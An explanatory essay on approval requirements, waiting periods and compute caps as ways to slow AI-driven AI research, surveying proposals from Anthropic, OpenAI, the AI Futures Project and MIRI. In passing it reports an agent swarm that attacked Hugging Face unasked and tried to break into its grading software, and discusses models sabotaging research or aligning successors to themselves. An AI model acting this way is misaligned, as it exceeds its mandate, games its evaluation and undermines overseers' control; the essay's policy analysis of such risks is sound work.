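# Approval requirements for AI self-modification as a brake on a software intelligence explosion

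## The software feedback loop and where approval would enter it

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of developing the next ones. A better model speeds up the research, which produces a still better model, and the cycle repeats. Using AI to build better AI, with or without people in the process, is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. If each round also makes the next one quicker, progress could accelerate sharply without new or better chips, which is known as a *software intelligence explosion*. One possible safeguard is a *gate*, a point in development that work may not pass until an authorised human approves it (an *approval requirement*) or a set time has passed (a *waiting period*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a waiting period in November 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on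 AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones.

The underlying idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) quotes his forecast of an "intelligence explosion" after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind." Today's version involves a company's research department in which AI does a growing part of the work, rather than the single machine Good had in mind. We go through that work in order before considering where an approval requirement might enter.

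### Once round the loop

A round begins when a person or an AI system proposes a change, such as a different model architecture, a new mix of training data, or a faster routine for the chips. Some proposals only add training material. Toner and colleagues report that at the July 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built.

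Next come experiments, usually on a small scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a miniature version that the company runs with each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Mythos Preview reached an average speedup of about 52 times in April 2026, where a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. (The multiple depends heavily on how much slack the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.)

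The company then collects the changes that worked and trains a new model on many chips, which can take months. Small-scale results do not always hold at this larger scale. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the measured performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

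Once the new model is trained, staff test what it can do and whether it behaves safely. Then they put it to work inside the company, often before the public sees it, and it helps write the next set of proposals. The time taken by one full loop is the *generation time*.

People still carry out several of these steps. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), humans at the company still choose what to work on, pick out the promising ideas and findings, and decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system. Anthropic likewise finds that Claude lags furthest behind people in choosing goals. The loop therefore already includes plenty of human approval, but much of it is there because the models cannot yet do that part well. An approval requirement would keep a human decision or a waiting period in place even after the models could.

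### Why existing chips are enough

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, counts basically everything except the hardware as software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025): the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the data, the many small settings, the prompts, and the "scaffolding", the code that lets a model use tools or work alongside other models. A company that finds a better training method can try it on the chips it already owns, without waiting for new chips to be designed and factories to be built. The same chips can then run more copies of an AI researcher or train a stronger one, so the gain feeds back into software research.

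Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, both for training models and for running them. This figure is a judgement that falls between two estimates. For training language models, the research group Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of roughly eight months (with a 95% interval of five to 14), which leaves out improvements made after the main training. For running them, an informal analysis gives 3.6 months, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. If six months is right, chips that can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher today could run 40,000 equally capable copies a year from now. These rates come from a period when humans did most of the research, and how much faster AI researchers would make progress is disputed.

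If each new model takes three months to train, a full round of the loop takes at least three months, however fast the other steps are. Forethought considers training time and the fixed supply of chips for experiments the two main obstacles, and thinks both will slow progress but not necessarily stop it from accelerating. More efficient training can shorten the run, and some improvements don't need a big run. A single innovation in fine-tuning, prompting or scaffolding often improves performance in a particular domain as much as five times the training computation would. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise reported that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs."

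In the broad sense that matters for a feedback loop, *self-modification* is any change an AI system makes to itself or to the models, code or training that will produce its successor. The system does not have to rewrite itself as it runs. When Claude edits training code, its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) stay the same, but the edit changes the next Claude. Self-modification in this sense is already routine. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, though presumably much of that code has nothing to do with training models.

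Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI, write the process as a formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is version k of the thing being modified, Φ is the feedback on how well it works, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. X can be the model, the scaffolding around it or the environment in which it learns. X can also be the improver itself, and the process is strictly recursive only in that case. The survey treats an AI correcting a draft answer as a separate case, because nothing carries over to the next task. It also notes that a more capable system isn't necessarily better at producing further improvements. For example, a model that gets better at translation may not speed up the loop. Ideally, a brake would apply only to changes that strengthen the improver. Those changes seem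 hard to isolate in practice, because the improver consists largely of general coding and reasoning skill, which customers also pay for.

### Four places for a gate

The most fine-grained place to require approval is **each change to code or training**. Software companies have long used code review, in which a second engineer reads a change before it joins the shared codebase. Under an approval requirement, every AI-written change relevant to model development would need approval from a human, most naturally an engineer on the team that owns the code. These decisions would come many times a day. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic for just one class of error. Anthropic also uses an automated Claude reviewer to look for bugs and security flaws before a change can merge.

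**The start of a training run** is much rarer if only large runs count. Research teams launch small runs all the time, so a rule would need a size threshold, above which a company might face the decision a few times a year. The natural approvers are the company's leaders, advised by safety staff, or a regulator. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Requiring this before a run continues would allow approval to be withdrawn partway through. Companies do hold runs back. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’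 Cyber Threshold* (2026).

An approval gate could apply to **the first use of a new model inside the company**, a stage between training and release that outsiders rarely see. Until the gate opened, staff could test the model but not work with it. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company has since begun to rewrite, shows who might decide: a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an outside auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a legal minimum number of days had passed, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor's consent would be needed only in an emergency,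 to end the wait early for one named version. Such a gate would operate once per significant new model, or more often if the developer kept swapping in new versions. Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too but decided against it, partly because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

The narrowest approval requirement would apply at **the first use of a new model for AI research**. The company could already be using the model for other work, but not to build its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies at this point. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying that the wait covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models," and finds it woefully inadequate. The wait applies once to each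 model that advances the frontier and ends without anyone's approval. A true approval requirement would need sign-off from a safety board, a resident outside evaluator or a regulator. The approver would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which may be unclear when, for example, an engineer asks the new model to repair a data pipeline.

The loop closes at this last position, so a gate there interferes least with a company's other work. But a change to scaffolding can make the current system better at research without any new model, and only the gate on individual changes would cover it.

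### Catching bad changes and limiting speed

An approval requirement can catch bad changes, and it can also slow development. How well it catches bad changes depends on how well reviewers can spot bugs or dangerous tendencies, but it can slow development even if they find nothing. Suppose a committee takes three weeks to review each new model and approves them all. Its reviews offer little beyond reassurance, but they still slow development, provided that the new model can't contribute to the next round while it is under review.

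Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as a principle for legislation separate from testing and auditing. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's description of the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop." Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor to limit the rate of the chain reaction, regardless of the quality of the fuel. Amodei (2026) gives the reason for such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that capabilities should advance slowly enough "that risk prevention has time to keep up."

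An approval requirement can check changes or slow them down, and these purposes can conflict. Anthropic's automated reviewer is a decent check. When the company studied past incidents on claude.ai, it found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. But the reviewer is close to useless as a brake because it reads code so quickly. A bare 14-day wait works as a brake but is close to useless as a check. Tools that make reviewers faster can therefore improve checking, but they may weaken the brake. One gate can still do both jobs, as annawang's would by running safety tests during the wait. But the claim that approval could hold back an intelligence explosion is about speed, so a gate's record at finding bugs does little to support it.

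Gould and Bostock note that research continues while a new model awaits approval, with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The wait delays only the extra speedup that the new model would have provided.

### Latency and throughput

Approval gates slow the feedback loop in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Latency* is the time from a request to its answer, and *throughput* is the number of approvals that can be completed in a month.

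A waiting period adds latency but does not limit throughput, since ten models can wait through the same 14 days in parallel. Human review adds latency and also limits throughput. An engineer who needs 15 minutes to read a change and spends 160 hours a month on review can handle 640 changes a month. As long as fewer than that arrive, at a reasonably even pace, the latency stays near 15 minutes. If AI systems submit 800 a month, the backlog grows by 160 every month. After six months it reaches 960, and a new change waits about six weeks for review, even though each review still takes 15 minutes. A second reviewer would clear the backlog, but hiring more people would not shorten a three-week safety test.

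Whether latency or throughput matters more depends on what needs approval. A company that starts a handful of large training runs a year will never overload its approvers, so latency is almost all that matters. If individual code changes need approval, throughput becomes the limit first, and this happens sooner as the AI becomes more productive. It has already begun to happen without an approval rule. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code rose.

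## The case for approval requirements as a brake

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) quotes the letter. Pacing is milder than a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing how fast AI development goes, slower when institutions can't keep up and faster when they can, but complains that no one knows what it would involve in practice. A gate between a new model and the research on its successor is one of the more concrete answers. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

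1. AI-driven progress may outrun safety research and the public's response.
2. People are the slow part of the feedback loop.
3. Keeping them in the loop therefore limits its speed.
4. The time gained can go into work that lowers the risk.

### The argument, premise by premise

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for the first premise. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the software that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a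 botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The later swarm would only need to be more capable than the first, even if it behaved no worse. If capabilities improve faster than safety research, safety could fall behind even while that research makes progress.

Misalignment, in which a model's aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intended, might also become harder to understand. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's warning that misalignment, which is rare in today's models, could become more common and "less understood until we lose control of them." Anthropic writes only that full recursive self-improvement "might" raise the risk of losing control. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs are gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct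 and that Anthropic has no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

People are the slow part of AI research largely because they still do so much of it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, divides the change into three stages. In the first, humans design the experiments, write the code and grade the results, with some help from AI. In the second, where Parekh places the industry now, AI does most of this while humans supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the supply of computing power would then set the pace almost entirely, and that engineers would move into oversight and verification. Taking people out of the research would therefore remove an unintended brake, and an approval requirement would put one back. How much this matters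 depends on how much people slow the research now. If computing power already limits progress more than staff do, removing people would change less than proponents of approval requirements fear.

The third premise seems the safest, at least in a weak form. If a new model can't work on its successor until a person approves, the pace of approvals limits how fast new models can join the loop. A fixed waiting period has a similar effect and can't be rushed, whereas a company with a rival a few weeks ahead may well press its reviewers to approve sooner. But a waiting period also ends on schedule even if nobody has reviewed anything.

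Amodei thinks extra time has only recently become useful. The calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers can work on the resulting problems directly. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. It would also give society more time to decide how to use the technology.

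Anthropic's recent experience is some evidence that a company can make use of a delay. It put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay freed people to work on security and monitoring and helped the company fix more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff had already moved from the main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more were following, including several of the most senior.

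More labor speeds up fixing security holes, however, but may not speed up alignment research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Its members do not think the field is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and they think many years of slowdown would be necessary to make the risk very small. Amodei's proposal also falls short of its own target, since a 60-to-90-day wait produces a delay of months in published models, not the year or two hoped for in the September essay.

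### Amodei's speed limit

In November, Amodei proposed a rule based on this argument. After training a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities," a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Häggström quotes the full passage, including the spectrum that Amodei wants the rule to divide.

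At one end of this spectrum are uses of AI that Amodei calls "mundane and unremarkable." For years, AI companies have used models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other end is what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which a model builds its successor on its own, that successor builds another, and no human intervenes or understands what is going on. AI can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let it. The waiting period is supposedly a principled way to draw a line between the two.

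The 60-day wait is an odd restriction because it limits only how soon a new model can start work, not what work it can do. After 60 days, a company could use the model for anything from filtering data to building a successor unaided. Each model in a chain could still build the next without anyone understanding the process, as long as each one waited 60 days. People could use that time to find out what each new model was like, but the wait alone doesn't require them to do so, or to attempt it.

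For that, Amodei relies on the rest of the proposed law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This power resembles an approval requirement, except that a company can go ahead unless the government objects. A shortage of staff at the regulator would therefore not slow development, as it would under an approval requirement.

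Another of Amodei's principles comes closer to a true approval requirement. Past certain capability thresholds, the law would block training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security, so someone would have to judge whether the gains were enough. Lifland warns that contested judgement calls are very hard to avoid given the current science of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project still wants the government to have the power to block, because it thinks trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work would be worse.

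The speed limit also requires a judgement about what "significantly" means. A company could make a series of small upgrades, none of them a significant step beyond the last, and never trigger the wait. annawang's proposal for a wait before internal use addresses this sensibly by comparing each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so that small steps add up. annawang also gives a reason to let the wait grow over time: more capable models may have problems that short tests tend to miss, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a task takes a long time.

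### What Anthropic and OpenAI do already

Like the proposed law, Anthropic's 14-day rule requires a wait, but a much shorter one. It covers only capabilities research, and Parekh notes that safety and security teams can use a new model straight away. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and "a first small step," and says the company may lengthen it. Reuters sees the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei argues that even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

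Häggström assumes that once self-improvement takes off, Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from being unable to stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. The rule would then delay that point by six times 14 days, or 84 days. Both assumptions are generous to Anthropic, since Häggström suspects that six generations is far too many, and research with older models would continue. Lifland is more positive about the rule. The AI Futures Project calls its effect "non-negligible" if it lasts throughout *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts, and thinks it's good to practise the technique. The practice may well be more valuable than the 14-day delay, since a future regulator would have to make the same distinction between capabilities research and other work.

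Anthropic's pretraining delay combines a fixed wait with an approval requirement. The delay lasts until at least January, however well the safety work goes. After that, Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, so someone at the company has to approve training before it starts.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release. Quick approval would barely slow the self-improvement loop, while a refusal could keep a model out of use indefinitely. The effect also depends on what researchers may do with a model before the review. If they can already use it to develop the next model, the loop is running before the review takes place.

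### The nine-month rule

In August 2026, in the week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project drew up four tentative options for US regulation, including a temporary pause and limits on how companies use their computing power. The option most directly concerned with the loop would let companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. A nine-month wait would be at least three times as long as Amodei's initial wait, and it would apply to every model, whether or not it was a significant advance.

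Auditors would enforce the rule by judging whether a model's activity amounted to conducting or assisting AI research. The project thinks this "seems doable with some iteration." It would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

A later post from the project, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), calls this a deployment lag and describes a slightly looser version. With a nine-month lag, a company could also use a newer model if it was no more capable than the ones it trained nine months ago. This would presumably let the company switch to a cheaper or safer model of the same capability. A "freeze" would instead bar all models above a fixed capability level from AI research. The post rates lags and freezes as about as good as a cap on computing power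 for capabilities research, or slightly worse, and recommends combining them with such a cap if possible.

The nine-month rule doesn't seem to come from Hubinger, although the August post credits Hubinger with inspiring a different proposal, a minimum share of computing power for safety research. Hubinger's argument about internal deployment came later. According to elifland and romeo, by November Hubinger was advocating blocks on internal deployment rather than shifting computing power to other uses, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. This is closer to an approval requirement than to a fixed waiting period, because a model would presumably stay out of use until its assessment was good enough, however long that took.

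The AI Futures Project also prefers a system based on risk, if a government can run it well. Such a system slows a company only when that reduces the risk, and it gives companies a reason to choose safer methods even when they cost more. A fixed wait delays a well-understood model as long as an alarming one. But the project worries that companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and that a malicious government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed wait is harder to dispute because it depends on the date a model finished training. Approvals look better if the assessors are competent and independent; otherwise, a fixed wait may be safer.

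### What else a wait might achieve

The AI Futures Project expects the nine-month rule to have the largest effect where takeoff is fastest, which is also where it sees the most danger. A 60-day wait could lengthen a year-long round of the loop by about 16%, but it could triple a round that AI has cut to 30 days. These are upper limits, because work with the previous model continues during the wait. Compared with reserving minimum shares of computing power for other uses, the project expects the nine-month rule to allow faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. It considers time at the high levels more valuable, partly because the AIs available by then can help with alignment.

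This could make the rule easier to accept for people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, since on their view it wouldn't slow progress much. That seems right for a 60-day wait but less so for a nine-month one. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and Reuters reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company that had to use nine-month-old models for its research would progress noticeably more slowly even without an explosion. Auditors would also look through its work, which a sceptic might reasonably resent.

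A wait could also protect the next model from the current one. An AI that writes training code and prepares training data might be able to sabotage the research, or to train its successor to share its aims. Under the nine-month rule, people would have nine months to test the first model capable of this before it could work on AI research. This benefit doesn't depend much on whether the wait slows progress overall.

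The brake depends on somebody acting on the test results. After the nine months, the model can start work even if the tests have found a problem, unless another rule prevents it. The AI Futures Project considers a company that catches a model trying to align its successor to itself. It argues that a slowdown would probably help, but that the company should withdraw the model until it has good mitigations. Exemptions are another weakness. Anthropic's new models can do safety and security work from the first day, and a misaligned model could perhaps influence its successor through that work.

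The project's third claimed benefit is that the public would probably get access to a model before its developer used it for AI research. At present the order is often the reverse. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compares Anthropic's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026 and finds that the internal ones were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index. If a company had to wait nine months before using a model for its own AI research, it would have a strong incentive to sell the model in the meantime. Governments and the public could then see what the model could do and respond.

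A waiting period doesn't require a release, and 14 days is too short to make much difference. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Unless that changes, its next models will probably start doing AI research before most outsiders can try them.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's wait but would close this gap by requiring at least 90 days of public deployment before a model could help build its successor. A company that kept its best model secret could then not use it to build the next one. Brinton would likewise allow only publicly released models in internal research, but accepts that this wouldn't be enough to pace AI without other measures.

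Patel argues that a company should take smaller risks before larger ones. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises him as saying that a company that can't stop users from "jailbreaking" a model (getting round its safeguards) to do harm definitely shouldn't use that model for recursive self-improvement. This argument moves rather quickly from misuse by users to misbehaviour by the model itself. A model that would help a stranger plan a cyberattack may be safe for Anthropic's engineers to use, and a model that refuses every harmful request could still sabotage its successor. Releasing the model publicly first would probably reveal some problems that internal testers miss, which is a decent reason to do it, but it would also give attackers access months before the company could use the model for AI research.

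### Doubts about the strategy behind the speed limit

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with much of the proposed legislation but objects to the thinking behind it. Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small." Mowshowitz takes this to mean that excellent operations and moderate caution will be enough, and objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but disputes whether that will continue. If safeguards become less effective, testers may still miss a problem during a 60-day wait because they don't know how to look for it.

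The other objection concerns competition. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top," where a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence so that it can lead, which encourages others to race. That isn't worth it if even the "top" isn't safe enough, and a company could set an example from second place. The 14-day wait fits this criticism. Parekh reports Amodei's remark that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 60 to 90 days on its own could lose much of its lead.

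Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to push others to raise their standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He responds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz considers that record mixed.

The proposed law is probably the better answer. If every frontier company in the country had to wait, none would fall behind its domestic rivals by waiting, and much less would depend on Anthropic's good intentions. Amodei and Mowshowitz also agree that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further, so a state could perhaps require a longer wait. Häggström doesn't think Anthropic should wait for a law, and argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

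## The case for slowing AI research by stronger means

The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods and would lengthen them, but it doesn't think they provide nearly enough time. In the project's response to Amodei's November essay, Lifland argues that it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the US is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American companies would resume their work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

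Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build AI first and because safe development seems possible. The AI Futures Project was itself less sure in August, when some members thought it would clearly be good to start slowing AI aggressively right away, while others thought the effect would be neutral or weakly good.

### Months or years

How long a slowdown needs to last depends mostly on how hard alignment is. If another year or two of work would be enough, as Amodei hopes, a long enough waiting period might provide much of that time. The AI Futures Project thinks the work will take many years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call for a worldwide halt until researchers solve the critical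 alignment problems, which could take decades.

Scher and colleagues argue that training a model sets billions or trillions of numbers, which nobody can read well enough to tell what goals the model has, let alone correct by hand. Developers haven't solved much easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure, which rules out learning by trial and error. They think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their case doesn't require certainty that alignment will fail.

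Problems that appear late would also make a long halt harder to use well. If the worst problems don't show up in today's models, researchers who spend 20 years with models of similar ability may not encounter them either. They would have to make progress through theory and a better understanding of existing models. Amodei complained that the 2023 pause proposals offered nothing useful to do with the time, and a weaker form of that complaint might apply here.

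Both groups estimate that China would catch up within about a year if only the US stopped, so a longer slowdown needs an agreement. Under the MIRI proposal, the US and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP (the individual calculations that chips perform). The coalition would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the coalition would forbid another run of that size.

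The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they get more capability out of a training run of the same size. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. Any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility.

The plan therefore requires approval only for training runs well below the frontier. The coalition forbids training frontier models, so no approver has to decide whether one is safe. Scher and colleagues accept that this ban would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

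The AI Futures Project also thinks international agreements could give the world years more time, potentially decades. But it warns that chips nobody is using to improve AI could pile up during a long agreement and drive a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. A halt that fails after ten years might therefore leave the world with less time during the dangerous takeoff period than if there had been no halt.

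One company could also pause first and see who follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier company stop its large training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if others didn't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, Irving disputes that it is simply easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. Such a promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about each other, which they seldom do. Irving's plan seems to have the same difficulty, since the company must still decide whether its rivals have really paused.

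### A cap on research compute

Among restrictions short of a pause, the AI Futures Project is most interested in a *compute cap*, a limit on the share of a company's computing power that may go to improving AI capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains how it would work.

The company first logs every job on its chips, including who started it, what model and data it used, and how many chip-hours it took. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company converts the hours on its different chips into a common unit and publishes the totals, and an outside auditor verifies them. On the proposal's website, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a disclosure every two weeks, with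 an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work.

By one estimate, additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under heavy pressure to misreport. That is accurate enough to distinguish a company that spends 15% of its compute on capabilities from one that spends 60%, but perhaps not from one that spends 20%.

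The disclosures are useful even without a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a waiting period also needs them, because an auditor has to know what all the chips are doing to be sure that none is running a model that should still be waiting. Approval of large training runs requires them too. This seems right, and it weakens one attraction of a simple gate, because a rule about dates is easy to write but about as hard to audit as a cap.

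The next step is to reallocate compute from capabilities research to other uses. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Non-capabilities research and the classifiers that detect misuse also get more. Most of the freed chips earn money, so a company could bear a cap more easily than idle data centres.

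The stricter August version suggested reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which left 5% for capabilities research. Companies would have to publish their safety results, with limited exceptions. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably distinguish safety research from capabilities research. But the publication requirement would give a company little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research, since it would pay for the work and all its competitors would share the benefits.

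Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement or the AI Futures Project's international plan. They say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

An economic model gives some reason to doubt that capabilities research is the best source of compute for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. If a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, extra early safety research using compute taken only from customers reduces this to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities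 research, and it doesn't delay any capability. The AI Futures Project would do roughly the opposite and move compute towards customers.

But the regulator in Gan's model can delay capabilities only up to a deadline, so Gan doesn't compare either option with a pause of many years. The model also assumes that more compute produces safety knowledge. If progress on alignment depends mainly on people having time to think, a slowdown would be worth more than Gan finds.

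### Why less compute slows progress at every level

A company needs ideas and also needs to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If a company had a tenth of the compute for experiments but the same labour, including work by AIs, its software would improve at about 35% of the previous rate (10^−0.45). A cap on compute could also reduce labour, because AI workers run on chips too.

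Fewer experiments are only part of the effect, because training needs compute too. Suppose that capability depends on E, all the useful training computation so far. E grows each year by T × S, where T is the raw computation the company spends on training and S is the efficiency of its software. The rate of progress is then T × S / E. A tenfold cut in research compute, spread evenly over experiments, AI workers and training, has these effects:

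1. T falls tenfold, so progress immediately becomes ten times slower. The company doesn't lose the models it already has.
2. Software keeps improving, and each remaining chip-hour does more useful training. Progress partly recovers, until capability is growing as fast as software efficiency.
3. Software efficiency itself now grows more slowly, because the company runs fewer experiments and fewer AI workers.
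4. To reach any given capability with fewer chips, the company needs better software than it would have needed before. The easy improvements run out sooner, so software progress slows further.

Once progress has settled, it is slower by a factor of

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where k is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If they don't get harder at all (β = 0), N is just k. If they get harder extremely quickly, N approaches the full ten. With k = 2.8 and β = 1, N is about 5.3. Capability doesn't appear in the formula, so the slowdown is roughly the same early and late in takeoff. Simulations with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model give a median of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

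A cap of 15% is a milder cut. A company that now uses 64% of its compute on capabilities would have to reduce that compute by a factor of a little over four, which under the same assumptions gives a slowdown by a factor of just under three. A percentage cap also allows more compute for capabilities as the company buys chips. If total compute quadrupled, 15% of it would be nearly as much as the company used on capabilities before the cap.

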